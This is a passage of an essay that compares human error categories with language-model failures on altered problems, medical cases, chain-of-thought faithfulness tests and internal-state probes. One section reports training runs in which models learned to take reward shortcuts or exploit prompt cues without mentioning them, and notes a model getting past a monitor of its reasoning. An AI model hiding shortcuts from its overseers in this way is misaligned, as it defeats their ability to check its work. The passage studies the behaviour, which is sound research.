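A model that has memorised answers should fail as soon as the numbers change. MetaMath-13B did roughly this, with its score on problems from the published training set falling from 32 to 7 per cent. A model that relies on a procedure should still solve problems with new numbers but fail when the procedure stops working, as o1-mini did on some problems. A model that works from the meaning of the problem should still solve it after either change.

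The drop in the last column overstates how much the models rely on learned procedures, because the altered problems were also harder. Huang and colleagues read 20 error cases and attributed 40 per cent of o1-mini's errors and 25 per cent of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to assumptions or methods carried over from the original problems. This rough estimate would mean that misapplied procedures account for about half of o1-mini's drop.

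In one original problem, three people are chosen at random from ten at a round table, and the probability that they sit in consecutive seats is 1/12. In the altered version, they are chosen in order, and the second person must be sitting next to both the first and the third. This puts the second person in the middle, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet reduced this to the original condition and answered 1/12.

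When Huang and colleagues ran that problem 20 times, Claude got it right in half the runs, and only 30 per cent of its errors came from the old condition. In another problem, o1-mini correctly found that 10 and 13 satisfied an equation, but gave both, as the original problem had required, when the new one asked for the smallest. It made this error in a quarter of 20 runs and made no other errors. Neither case is a clear rule-based mistake by the repeated-run signature. The o1-mini error looks more like capture by habit, since the method was sound and only the final step followed the old problem. Huang and colleagues count both as memorisation, so their category probably mixes slips with mistakes.

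### Rigidity in reasoning models

A model that writes at length has more chances to notice that a method doesn't fit, but also more room to carry it out. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 84 altered mathematics problems and 80 altered puzzles. In one, the pair of rabbits from the Fibonacci puzzle is "permanently infertile", so the population never grows. A reasoning model changed this to "temporarily infertile" and calculated the usual sequence.

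To exclude misreading, Jang and colleagues counted only the runs in which the model's early reasoning showed that it had taken in the changed condition. A second language model made that judgement. Each pair of figures gives accuracy in those runs, first for the ordinary model or mode and then for its reasoning counterpart:

| Correct once the condition is noticed (%) | Altered AIME | Altered MATH-500 | Altered puzzles |
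|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 46 → 24 | 55 → 27 | 74 → 38 |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 55 → 49 | 61 → 49 | 66 → 52 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 58 → 57 | 42 → 40 | 80 → 66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59 → 50 | 57 → 56 | 70 → 69 |

Both versions were instructed to work step by step, so the test compares ordinary written steps with the much longer reasoning that models learn through reinforcement learning. It doesn't include direct answers. Qwen3-235B lost about half its accuracy when it reasoned at length. Gemini 2.5 Flash lost almost none on two of the three sets, so long reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model rigid.

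Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of a model's reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy fell steeply only when more than about 40 per cent of the paragraphs were closer to the original solution than to the altered one. In the reasoning models' wrong answers, the original solution took up a growing share of the text as the reasoning went on. One would expect this if the extra tokens mostly carry out the wrong procedure.

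Limiting Qwen3-32B's reasoning to 2,000 tokens raised its score on the altered AIME problems from 33 to 54 per cent but lowered its score on the originals from 75 to 31 per cent. A user who doesn't know which kind of problem they have can't choose the right limit in advance.

### Clinical cases that look familiar

*Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* (Kim, Podlasek and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with doctors on 100 multiple-choice medical questions written so that a familiar response is wrong. In one, a patient taking a blood thinner becomes less alert. The usual response is to scan the head for a bleed, but this patient was born without a brain, so the better choice is to ask for more information.

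Three physicians reviewed each question, and a majority had to agree that a medical graduate could reasonably answer it. Five other physicians scored 66 per cent on average. The best model, DeepSeek-R1, scored 52 per cent, and o1 scored 48 per cent. The models also gave the same answer across 15 runs more often than their accuracy justified, which is the pattern expected of rule-based mistakes.

Later models did much better. Shidara, Prem and colleagues (2026), in *Advances in LLM Reasoning Enable Flexibility in Clinical Problem-Solving*, gave the same questions to models from 2025. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 75 per cent, and GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 Fast had scores statistically indistinguishable from the physicians'. On the 20 questions that most physicians missed, Claude was reliably right on 55 per cent and reliably wrong on 25 per cent. The questions were public, so some may have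 been in the models' training data, but the improvement is large enough that the 2024 scores shouldn't be used to describe current models.

Kim and colleagues didn't include an ordinary version of each case, so a wrong answer doesn't prove that the model knew the usual rule. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides that comparison with 5,383 pairs of cases. Each pair has a typical case of one disease and a near copy in which the decisive evidence points to another. When GPT-5 had diagnosed the typical case correctly, it repeated that diagnosis, now wrong, for 52 per cent of the near copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 61 per cent and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for 43 per cent.

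These rates could reflect missing knowledge instead of a misapplied rule. Chen and colleagues chose cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally likely, and GPT-5 got only 54 per cent of the typical cases right. A model that couldn't tell the two diseases apart and chose between them at random would get about half of the typical cases right and repeat its diagnosis on about half of the near copies, which is close to GPT-5's result.

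Some evidence suggests that the models did have the knowledge. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 checked the near copies before the test, and at least two of them had to agree that the evidence supported the new diagnosis. For each new diagnosis, at least one of GPT-5 and Gemini therefore accepted it when someone proposed it. Checking a diagnosis is easier than finding one, so this doesn't prove that the models had the knowledge.

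None of these clinical tests includes a model released in 2026. Scores rose so much between 2024 and 2025 that an analyst will have to run the tests again to learn whether a current model makes these mistakes.

### Matching the errors to Reason's list

*Human Error* lists seven ways in which people misapply good rules. Four of them have plausible counterparts in these results.

Rigidity means sticking to a practised method when a simpler one is available, as Luchins's subjects did. The altered puzzles come closest to this, because many have a trivial answer but the models give the usual elaborate solution instead.

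A countersign is a cue that the rule doesn't apply, such as the missing brain or the word "infertile". Models ignore countersigns in different ways. Chen and colleagues report that in over a third of GPT-5's errors on the paired cases, the model never mentioned the decisive evidence. In others, it mentioned the evidence but gave it too little weight or explained it away. An analyst can tell these errors apart by reading the chain of thought, which is useful because pointing out the evidence should help most when the model has overlooked it.

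Rule strength is the advantage a rule gains from past success, which can lead to its use even when it only partly matches the situation. Vilar, Dantas Filho and colleagues (2026) describe a possible case in *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions*. Scrum is a method of organising software teams, and its official guide ties the list of planned work, the Product Backlog, to a Product Goal. One true-or-false question says that the Product Backlog "might" commit to a Product Goal. The expected answer is false because the commitment is compulsory. GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek Chat 3.2 all answered "true" under every type of prompt, and their explanations correctly linked the two terms. The association seems to have influenced their answers more than the word "might" did.

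The same three models also answered that the Product Owner, who manages that list, is mainly responsible for engaging stakeholders. This answer is common in the industry, but the official guide gives the job to the whole team. The models' answer did not change even when the prompt instructed them to base it on the guide.

First exceptions, in which a person meets a case that breaks a trusted rule for the first time, are the hardest category to establish in a model because outsiders rarely know which exceptions it met in training. These errors could also be more persistent in models than in people. A doctor who misses meningitis once will probably remember it, but a model's weights stay fixed in use, so without a stored note it can respond to the same exception as if it were new each time. Researchers could study first exceptions by training small models on a rule with no exceptions, then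 adding one, ten or a hundred and measuring how many it takes to change the response.

### Misreading and mistrust

A model can answer an altered problem wrongly without applying a stored procedure. It may have misread the changed word, or read it correctly and treated it as the user's mistake.

Misreading explains little of the failure on the puzzles. Jang and colleagues found that Qwen3-235B, when reasoning, registered the changed condition in 97 per cent of runs but answered correctly in only 38 per cent. They found that OpenAI's o4-mini registered the condition in only 40 per cent of runs, but OpenAI does not show the full chain of thought, so the judging model may have had little evidence.

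A more serious possibility is that the model takes the prompt's wording to be a mistake. Reasoning models in this study sometimes suggested that the prompt contained a typing or translation error. One prompt stated that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi, and the model treated "not" as a typo. This can be reasonable, because someone who types a famous puzzle with one word changed may well have meant the original.

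Jang and colleagues therefore added hints that the problem contained no errors and that the model should follow it as written. Depending on the hint, Qwen3-32B's score rose from 33 per cent to between 38 and 45 per cent on the altered AIME problems, and from 35 to between 38 and 47 per cent on the altered MATH-500 problems. The smaller gains could be due to chance. Some of the errors probably occurred because the model treated the alterations as mistakes, but most remained after the hints.

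The Scrum question has a different weakness. "True" is a defensible answer, because in ordinary English something that must happen also might happen. The models may have read the word as most people would, in which case the question is at fault.

A better experiment would put the same odd condition into an unfamiliar problem, such as one about permanently infertile voles in a field, with nothing to suggest the Fibonacci puzzle. If the model handles the voles correctly but not the rabbits, it can interpret and apply the condition, so familiarity must be causing the failure. The researcher could then tell the model that someone changed the rabbit puzzle on purpose. If an error disappears, the model had probably treated the condition as unintended. The errors that remain are the best candidates for rule-based mistakes.

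### Procedures supplied to the model

Failures of a skill file should be easier to classify than those of a learned template, because the file states its rule explicitly. Zhou and colleagues warn that poor matching between a task and a library of skills can activate an unsuitable procedure, which is a triggering error. They also note that a skill can stop working when the software it depends on changes, which turns a good rule into a bad one. An agent that opens the right file and then skips a step has made a slip or a lapse.

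Choosing the right file is becoming harder as libraries grow. One of the platforms in the survey lists more than 700,000 skills.

The benefit has been measured most clearly with simpler kinds of help. Sun and colleagues found that supplying the one relevant rule improved most models' answers on most tasks, though not on questions that needed mathematical or physical theorems. Including irrelevant rules as well reduced the gain. On the family-relationship questions, adding two irrelevant rules lowered GPT-4o's score from 81 to 65 per cent and GPT-3.5 Turbo's from 95 to 64 per cent.

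A worked example can mislead even when it is correct and closely related to the task. Huang and colleagues showed models the original problem and its solution before asking them to solve an altered version. Where the original method still worked, nearly all the models improved. Where it didn't, the example supplied useful mathematics together with the wrong method. It helped large models correct 24 to 40 per cent of their earlier errors but caused new errors on almost the same scale, and most models gained less than 5 percentage points overall.

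Someone who writes a skill file should state both when to use it and when not to. They can test the file by running the agent with and without it on two sets of tasks, one where the procedure applies and one of similar tasks where it doesn't. If the file raises the score on the first set and lowers it on the second, the procedure is sound but its conditions are too broad.

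## Testing whether written reasoning does knowledge-based work

A chain of thought can compute an answer, replay a procedure the model already has, or justify an answer the model has already reached. Only computing the answer to an unfamiliar problem fits Rasmussen's knowledge-based level.

A model might be asked to write 100 in the invented number system whose columns are worth 1, 7 and 30. If it computes the answer, it works out that three thirties leave 10 and one seven leaves 3, so it writes 313. If it replays a procedure, it might respond to the 7 by converting to base 7 through repeated division and write 202. If it justifies its answer, it might have 313 in its internal states before it writes anything, then produce steps that play no part in the result. Those steps could match the computed chain word for word. Even the computed answer can't safely be called knowledge-based, because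 giving change in coins worth 1, 7 and 30 works the same way.

An analyst therefore has to establish that the text produced the answer rather than justifying it afterward, and that no stored procedure would have been enough to produce it. Most published tests check only the first condition.

### Cutting and corrupting the chain

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, devised tests that many later studies adapt. They gave a model with 175 billion parameters eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 short chains of thought for each question. They then cut each chain off after every sentence and asked the model for an answer. The chain changed the final answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems, but less than 10 per cent of the time on three sets of school science questions.

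In another test, a second model put a mistake into one sentence of the first model's written reasoning, and the first model continued from there. One problem stated that 30 per cent of a population owned a television and that 24 per cent of those owners had at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2 per cent. When the second model changed 24 to 20, the first calculated 6 per cent. The options didn't include 6, so it picked 4.67.

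The text clearly controlled that answer, but a stored routine for taking a percentage of a percentage would also have used the changed figure. A test for knowledge-based work should change the method the description calls for. If the edited reasoning said that 24 per cent of everybody owned four televisions, a model working from the description would not multiply, while a model replaying the routine would multiply anyway.

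Answers can also depend on the chain without becoming much more accurate. LogiQA, a set of logic questions from a Chinese civil service exam, ranked second for how much the answers depended on the chain, but writing the chain raised accuracy only from 42 to 43 per cent.

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, collected 1,218 comparisons from 110 papers to see where a chain of thought improves accuracy. It added an average of 14.2 percentage points in symbolic reasoning, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else, average accuracy rose from 56.1 to 56.8 per cent. In their own tests on MMLU, a broad collection of exam questions, as much as 95 per cent of the gain came from items with an equals sign in the question or the model's output.

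Sprague and colleagues then separated planning, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying out the plan. Much of the gain from written reasoning came from carrying out the plan, and an ordinary solver program did that part better. On this evidence, written reasoning in 2024 was mostly a way to keep track of steps while following a procedure, which is rule-based work. The study prompted its models to write out their steps, so it provides little evidence about models that have since learned to reason through reinforcement learning.

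### What a changed answer can hide

A chain of thought usually ends by stating its answer, and a model may copy that line. *The Last Word Often Wins*, a 2026 paper, proposes that a model reading a finished chain follows the stated answer more than the steps before it. Corrupting a middle step would then have little effect compared with corrupting the closing line, even if the model had needed that step when it wrote the chain. Experimenters can avoid this problem by deleting the stated answer before they corrupt any steps.

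*CRoS* (2026) points out a different flaw in cutting a chain short: this removes information, so the answer may change because the model is now guessing. This matters when developers use the test as a training target. Models rewarded when cutting changed their answers tended to write shorter, less informative chains. Those rewarded when an inserted mistake changed their answers tended to explore and correct themselves less.

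That second result exposes a problem with using Lanham's mistake test to measure knowledge-based work. A good knowledge-based reasoner should notice when a step contradicts the description of the problem. But a model that notices the inserted error and repairs it will give its original answer, so the test will count its reasoning as ignored.

Redundancy can also hide a step's effect. In *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026), altering a single important step often changed little, apparently because the model could recover the answer from the other steps. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), the experimenters flagged one kind of step as possibly inert and replaced its words with words from another problem's chain. Accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points, but it fell by 8.8 points on PrOntoQA, where each step of a logical deduction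 depends closely on earlier ones. Showing that steps are inert in one kind of problem is therefore poor evidence that they are inert in another.

### Reading the answer before the reasoning ends

Researchers can also train a probe, a small program that predicts the model's final answer from its internal states while the model is still writing. If the probe succeeds near the start of the chain, the later text may be justification for an answer the model had already computed.

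In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of predicting the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B partway through a chain of thought: using a probe, interrupting the model and forcing it to answer, and having another language model read the text so far. On MMLU questions, which mostly need recall, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, well before the model reading the text could predict the answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved gradually.

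Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose as the chain went on. A difference of zero means that accuracy from the internal states and accuracy from the text rose at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.227 even on GPQA-Diamond, the harder set. Stopping as soon as the probe's confidence was high cut the number of tokens by up to 80 per cent on MMLU and 30 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy.

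Smaller models reached the MMLU answers later. The probe for the 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 began near chance and became accurate only in the second half of the chain of thought. One model may therefore need written reasoning for a question that another can answer by recall alone. Rasmussen's levels likewise depend on who is doing the task.

Other studies also found decisions that came before most of the text. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found that a model often moves from passing guesses to a stable answer in a single step, and that further steps leave the probability of that answer unchanged. They could cut up to 55 per cent of the reasoning with little loss of accuracy. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied whether a model would call an outside tool. In some cases a probe could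 read the decision before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the model's internal states to push the decision the other way, it flipped in 7 to 79 per cent of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new choice.

But some decisions form late. In *Why2Speak* (2026), a probe did no better than a reading of the text alone through the first three-quarters of the chain. It scored between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, then jumped to 0.976 at the end.

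A probe can also appear to detect a decision when it is only detecting the next word. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, gave Qwen3.5-4B puzzles with several candidate answers and trained separate probes to predict the next candidate the model would mention and its final answer. Just before the model first named a wrong candidate, the probes identified that candidate 96.6 per cent of the time and the final answer 22.1 per cent of the time, against 18.6 per cent by chance. If the next candidate named had also been the final answer, the result would have looked like an early decision.

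Han and colleagues also found the opposite pattern with Qwen3-8B on MMLU, where the final answer was much easier to read than the next mention. This somewhat supports the finding that models settle easy MMLU questions early, although the two experiments differed in model, task and type of probe. An early readable answer may be only a first guess that the model would have revised. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realisations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe's prediction also shifted substantially, so at least some of the visible reconsidering was real.

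### Training the explanation away from the work

How a model's written reasoning relates to its answer also depends on what training rewards. In October 2026 Google described a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had also reached the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here is a way to score well without doing the intended task. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's safety report. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of training to 36.4 per cent by the end.

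If the 26 per cent rise and the two shares count the same shortcuts, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts at about the same rate. The penalty is therefore probably the cause, although the comparison rests on only one small run of each kind.

An analyst reading the later chains would have found a plausible account of honest work and might have classed a failure as a knowledge-based mistake. Training can also make models more open about what influenced their answers. In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues rewarded models during training for wrong answers that a cue in the prompt pointed to. Afterwards, 88 per cent of responses exploited the cue without saying so, compared with 6 per cent when the researchers had first taught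 the model to admit such influences. Rasmussen associated the ability to report with the higher levels, but developers can strengthen or weaken it through training, so it can't show what level a model is working at.

A chain of thought that hides a shortcut may still help produce the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint that influenced the model. Its test replaces the whole chain with three dots and counts the chain as faithful if the answer changes. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises Google's tests as showing that the model could often get past a monitor of its reasoning, but did worse on hard tasks when it did so. We would expect this if hard tasks need the written steps.

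### Two proofs and the denial that machines can plan

The best evidence that models work at the knowledge-based level comes from previously unsolved problems. Cummings wrote in 2021 that developing alternative plans of action, "even simple ones", lay outside machine learning for the foreseeable future. This was a reasonable view of driverless cars at the time, but as a claim about machine learning in general, it was refuted in November 2026.

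On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that Alpöge found the proof with Anthropic's Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Earlier that month, the startup Physical Superintelligence had proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture. The theorem means that a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions on most random inputs with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. According to *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (The Quantum Insider, 2026), the company's research system, which ran an unreleased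 Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run.

Some of the new planning for the Riemann hypothesis proof came from a person. Alpöge, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), described guiding the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is therefore strong evidence of what the two could do together, but weaker evidence that the model can choose an approach by itself. The Aaronson-Ambainis proof is better evidence of independent planning, although the software around the model may have supplied some of the structure, such as when to drop an approach and try another.

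Both proofs surely relied heavily on known techniques, as almost any proof does, but work that uses known techniques can still be knowledge-based. An engineer who works out why fluid is moving through a pipe with a closed valve uses old physics, but the work is knowledge-based because the engineer had no stored procedure for choosing which physics to apply or in what order. If a ready procedure for the Riemann hypothesis had existed, mathematicians would probably have used it in the past 167 years. Trial and error is also compatible with knowledge-based work, because Rasmussen counted it as a way of testing plans against a goal.

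The Lean check guarantees that the proofs are correct but can't show how the model found them. To measure the share of new planning, someone could mark each change of approach in the run's records, then ask specialists which approaches researchers had already recommended in the literature for that conjecture. Experts could do this for the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, since Scott Aaronson (2026) reports in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* that they have gone through the proof and understood it. The model's text probably did more than justify a proof it had already worked out. A shorter version of the Riemann proof still runs to 76,000 lines, and given the limited depth of a single pass, the network could not have settled all of that before it began to write.

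### Failures on unfamiliar problems

Success on open problems shows that knowledge-based work is possible, but Reason's classification is about how such work fails. *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features* (Heyman and Zylberberg, 2025) examines failures on graph colouring. The prompt lists points and the lines (edges) joining them, and the model must colour the points so that no edge joins two of the same colour. In a second version, the points are people choosing shirts, and no two friends may wear the same colour.

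On 500 problems with eight points and four colours, most models erred mainly by declaring solvable problems impossible. Heyman and Zylberberg searched the responses for edges the prompt had not listed. In 33 of its 39 false "impossible" answers on the mathematical version, DeepSeek-R1 had invented edges that would have made the answer correct. Grok 3 Mini at its low reasoning setting had done so in only 17 of 143. At the high setting, it made no errors on that version.

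Reasoning soundly from a wrong picture of the problem is very close to Reason's definition of a knowledge-based mistake. But the wrong pictures were more predictable than that label suggests. The invented edges tended to join the points with the highest numbers, especially 6 and 7, and in the shirt version the most common invented friendship was between George and Heather, the last two people on the list. Colouring a graph is also a textbook exercise, even if each graph is new. Some of these errors may be slips in using a list that was still in the prompt. To test this, an experimenter could have the model copy out the edges before starting. An invented edge in the copy would mean the picture was already wrong, while one that appeared only after a correct copy would look more like a slip.

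*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, prompted a dispute over a similar question. They gave reasoning models puzzles of increasing size and found that accuracy collapsed beyond a certain point, where the models also began to write less. Giving the models the method for solving the Towers of Hanoi barely helped. Lawsen's reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), objected that the longer Hanoi solutions hit output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so models that gave up on them were scored as failing.

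Neither side's Hanoi results are strong evidence about knowledge-based reasoning, because the puzzle has a famous method and a model that fails when given that method has failed at execution. Meyerson and colleagues later got a small model through more than a million moves by checking each step with a vote, which is consistent with an execution problem. The river crossing is more informative. Shojaee and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could solve a 31-move Hanoi puzzle but failed a solvable river crossing that needed only 11 moves. They suggested that the model had seen few such crossings in training. If so, familiarity mattered more than length, as Rasmussen's scheme would predict.

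In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) listed 28 elements of reasoning, such as setting goals, changing how one represents a problem, and working backwards from the answer. They marked where these appeared in about 192,000 reasoning traces from 18 models and in 54 recordings of people thinking aloud. On poorly defined problems, such as dilemmas and open-ended diagnosis, successful traces used a wider variety of elements, but the models narrowed to a rigid sequence of forward steps. People used more abstraction than the models did.

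This looks like a model falling back on a general-purpose procedure just when it should stop using one. Kargupta and colleagues also tested a remedy. For diagnosis problems, they had the model choose a strategy, then identify the relevant concepts, then organise the causes. Such guidance improved performance by up to 66.7 per cent on complex problems. The models evidently could do more than they did unprompted, which resembles the "reluctant rationality" that Reason saw in people. But guidance that sets the order of the steps is itself a rule, so the improvement may mean that models solve hard problems better with a better procedure, not that they have started to work without one. The human sample is also small, and Rasmussen would have been wary of treating what people say aloud as a record of how they think.

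### How these failures compare with Reason's list

*Human Error* gives several causes of knowledge-based mistakes, and the fit with language models is uneven.

People have a limited mental workspace, so they lose early parts of a problem as they take in later ones. A language model's context keeps the whole problem, but DeepSeek-R1 still reasoned from edges that were not in the list it was given. Because the network did not reliably use the list it had, a larger context would be unlikely to help, but a step that checks each claimed edge against the prompt might.

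Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for one's first idea, has a plausible counterpart in the tool-use experiment, where the models' written reasoning often justified a decision that the researchers had planted. The match is imperfect because people with this bias usually have some reason for their first idea. Boppana and colleagues' results on backtracking suggest that models change their answers when their internal prediction is unsettled. The bias should therefore be strongest where the answer is fixed early. Researchers could test this by introducing contrary evidence before and after the point at which a probe can predict the answer with confidence.

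Reason took his last two patterns from studies of people managing complex simulated systems. In thematic vagabonding, a person flits from issue to issue, and in encysting, a person lingers over one small detail. Kargupta and colleagues' rigid sequences are nearer to encysting, although a model that works through every item in order is not really fixed on one detail. An analyst could tell the two patterns apart by counting how often the approach changes in a failed chain and measuring how much text each approach takes up, since vagabonding would produce many short attempts and encysting one long one.

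### Whether errors scatter as reasoning lengthens

Reason expected knowledge-based mistakes to vary. If long reasoning marks unfamiliar problems, errors should scatter more as chains grow longer. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested something close to this by splitting a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance measures how far individual runs depart from that average. In one version of the calculation, each run scores 1 for the option it chose and 0 for the others, and the distances are sums of squared differences. For a question with four options, of which A is correct, 100 runs might look like this:

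| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Variance as share of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 B | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| 25 each of A, B, C and D | 0.75 | 0.75 | 50% |
| 90 A, 5 B, 5 C | 0.015 | 0.185 | 92.5% |

Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. By the repeated-run signature, the first row is a rule-based mistake, the second is improvisation or guessing, and the third is an occasional slip. The measure separates shared errors from inconsistent ones very well. But it is highest for the model that slips now and then, so a rising share could come from accumulated slips without any knowledge-based mistakes.

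The team collected at least 30 runs per question from models including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini. The tasks covered science and general knowledge questions, programming and safety. Across the models and tasks, errors were more incoherent on questions that led to longer reasoning. Because such questions are also harder, the team then split the runs on each question at the median length and compared the two halves. The longer runs were substantially more incoherent, though their average accuracy was similar.

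This comparison is the better test of Reason's prediction. Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 40 runs out of 100. If the 60 wrong runs all agree, variance makes up 40 per cent of the error. If they divide evenly among three wrong options, variance makes up 60 per cent. At the same accuracy on a question, more variance means less agreement among the wrong answers, which is the scatter expected of knowledge-based mistakes. However, errors spreading more evenly across questions could instead explain the averages.

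Longer reasoning doesn't seem to cause the incoherence. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. A run may go on much longer than usual for its question because the model isn't making progress. In their test with o4-mini, averaging several answers reduced variance in inverse proportion to the number averaged and left bias unchanged, as expected from the arithmetic.

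Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors were more consistent on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. We would expect this pattern if larger models had learned to solve most familiar problems and their remaining errors on easy questions came from shared gaps or bad rules. But the study did not measure familiarity, so it can't show that the scattered errors came from problems for which the models had no procedure.

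### Reasoning in internal states

All of these tests assume that extended reasoning appears as text, but some experimental models do it internally. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, fed the top layer's output back to the bottom layer as the next input, without turning it into a token. This gives the network more sequential steps. Geiping and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built a model that can run the same block of layers repeatedly before it produces each token.

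Hao and colleagues trained a small model, GPT-2, in this way. Compared with using a written chain, it did better on a task that required finding a path through a network of logical relations (97 per cent correct against 77.5 per cent) but worse on primary-school word problems. Hao and colleagues found signs that a single internal state could hold several possible next steps at once, so the model did not have to commit to one path early. People at the knowledge-based level seldom develop a second line of thought alongside the first, and a model without that limit might be less prone to encysting or confirmation bias.

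Such a model could do knowledge-based work and then give what looks like a direct answer. The mapping would have to define the knowledge-based level by what controls the steps, and an experimenter could no longer test for it by editing a written description. The nearest substitute would be to alter the internal state that represents part of the problem and see whether the later steps change to match. Lindsey and colleagues made this kind of edit when they replaced the network's representation of Texas with that of California, and the answer changed from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

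## Comparing which errors are noticed and corrected

Reason predicts that people will notice most of their own slips quickly but will often need someone else to point out their mistakes. If a language model's errors follow the same pattern, an analyst could use how readily the model detects an error as evidence of the error's type, without relying on the model's account of its reasoning.

### The human figures

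SKYbrary gives two sets of figures for how well people deal with their own errors:

| | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed, average | 86% | 73% | 70% |
| Noticed, range | 75–95% | 50–90% | 50–80% |
| Noticed and corrected | about 70% | about 50% | about 25% |

The ranges overlap too much to infer an error's type from whether the person noticed it. Correction rates fall more steeply than detection rates between slips and lapses and knowledge-based mistakes. If the detection and correction figures describe the same errors, people correct about four-fifths of the slips and lapses they notice, but only about a third of the knowledge-based mistakes. Reason, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, points out that the ideal plan is not always obvious, so people can still disagree about a mistake after someone has noticed it.

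SKYbrary cites no study for either set of figures. Alexander traces the 86 per cent figure to Reason, who averaged results from laboratory studies by Allwood, by Rizzo and colleagues, and by Bagnara and colleagues. The 73 and 70 per cent figures probably come from the same studies. The origin of the correction figures is unclear.

In Allwood's statistics experiment, participants noticed 87 per cent of their execution errors but only 52 per cent of their errors in choosing a method. This is the order Reason predicted. The database experiment by Rizzo's team supports him less well. Its participants noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors, but in one of the two tasks the type made almost no difference: they missed 16 per cent of slips and lapses, 14 per cent of rule-based mistakes and 18 per cent of knowledge-based mistakes. In the other task they missed 5, 6 and 32 per cent. (The published percentages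 for slips in that task add up to only 96, so the 5 may be too low.)

In both tasks, people noticed rule-based mistakes about as often as slips. This is a problem for the mapping, because the best argument for a separate rule-based level was that its mistakes should be as predictable as slips but as hard to notice as knowledge-based mistakes. Even in people, the evidence that rule-based mistakes are as hard to notice as knowledge-based ones is mixed.

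The error types differed more in how people noticed them. In the first task, participants caught 72 per cent of slips and lapses by suddenly recognising a particular error. They caught 57 per cent of knowledge-based mistakes by first sensing that something was odd without knowing what. A chain of thought could show the same difference. The model might identify a particular error, as in "6 × 7 is 42, not 48", or only express a suspicion, as in "this total looks too large".

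These experiments can give detection rates because an experimenter recorded the errors that participants missed. Sellen (1994), in *Detection of Everyday Errors*, analysed nearly 600 errors from daily life that people had recorded in diaries, which can't give detection rates because they leave out errors that nobody noticed.

The laboratory rates may also greatly overstate how often people notice their errors in ordinary work. Alexander describes a 1962 hospital study in which an observer recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, who noticed none of them. More than a third were missed doses, and when a patient got worse, staff could attribute it to the illness. Whether people notice an error depends on the type of error and on the feedback they get.

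### Pilots who caught their own mistakes

Alexander's own study used reports to the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which pilots file partly because a report can protect them from penalties. Of 1,091 reports from commercial passenger flights, 245 described a specific error by the crew and how it came to light. Two researchers coded the performance level and the source of detection:

| Who noticed the error | Skill-based | Rule-based | Knowledge-based |
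|---|---|---|---|
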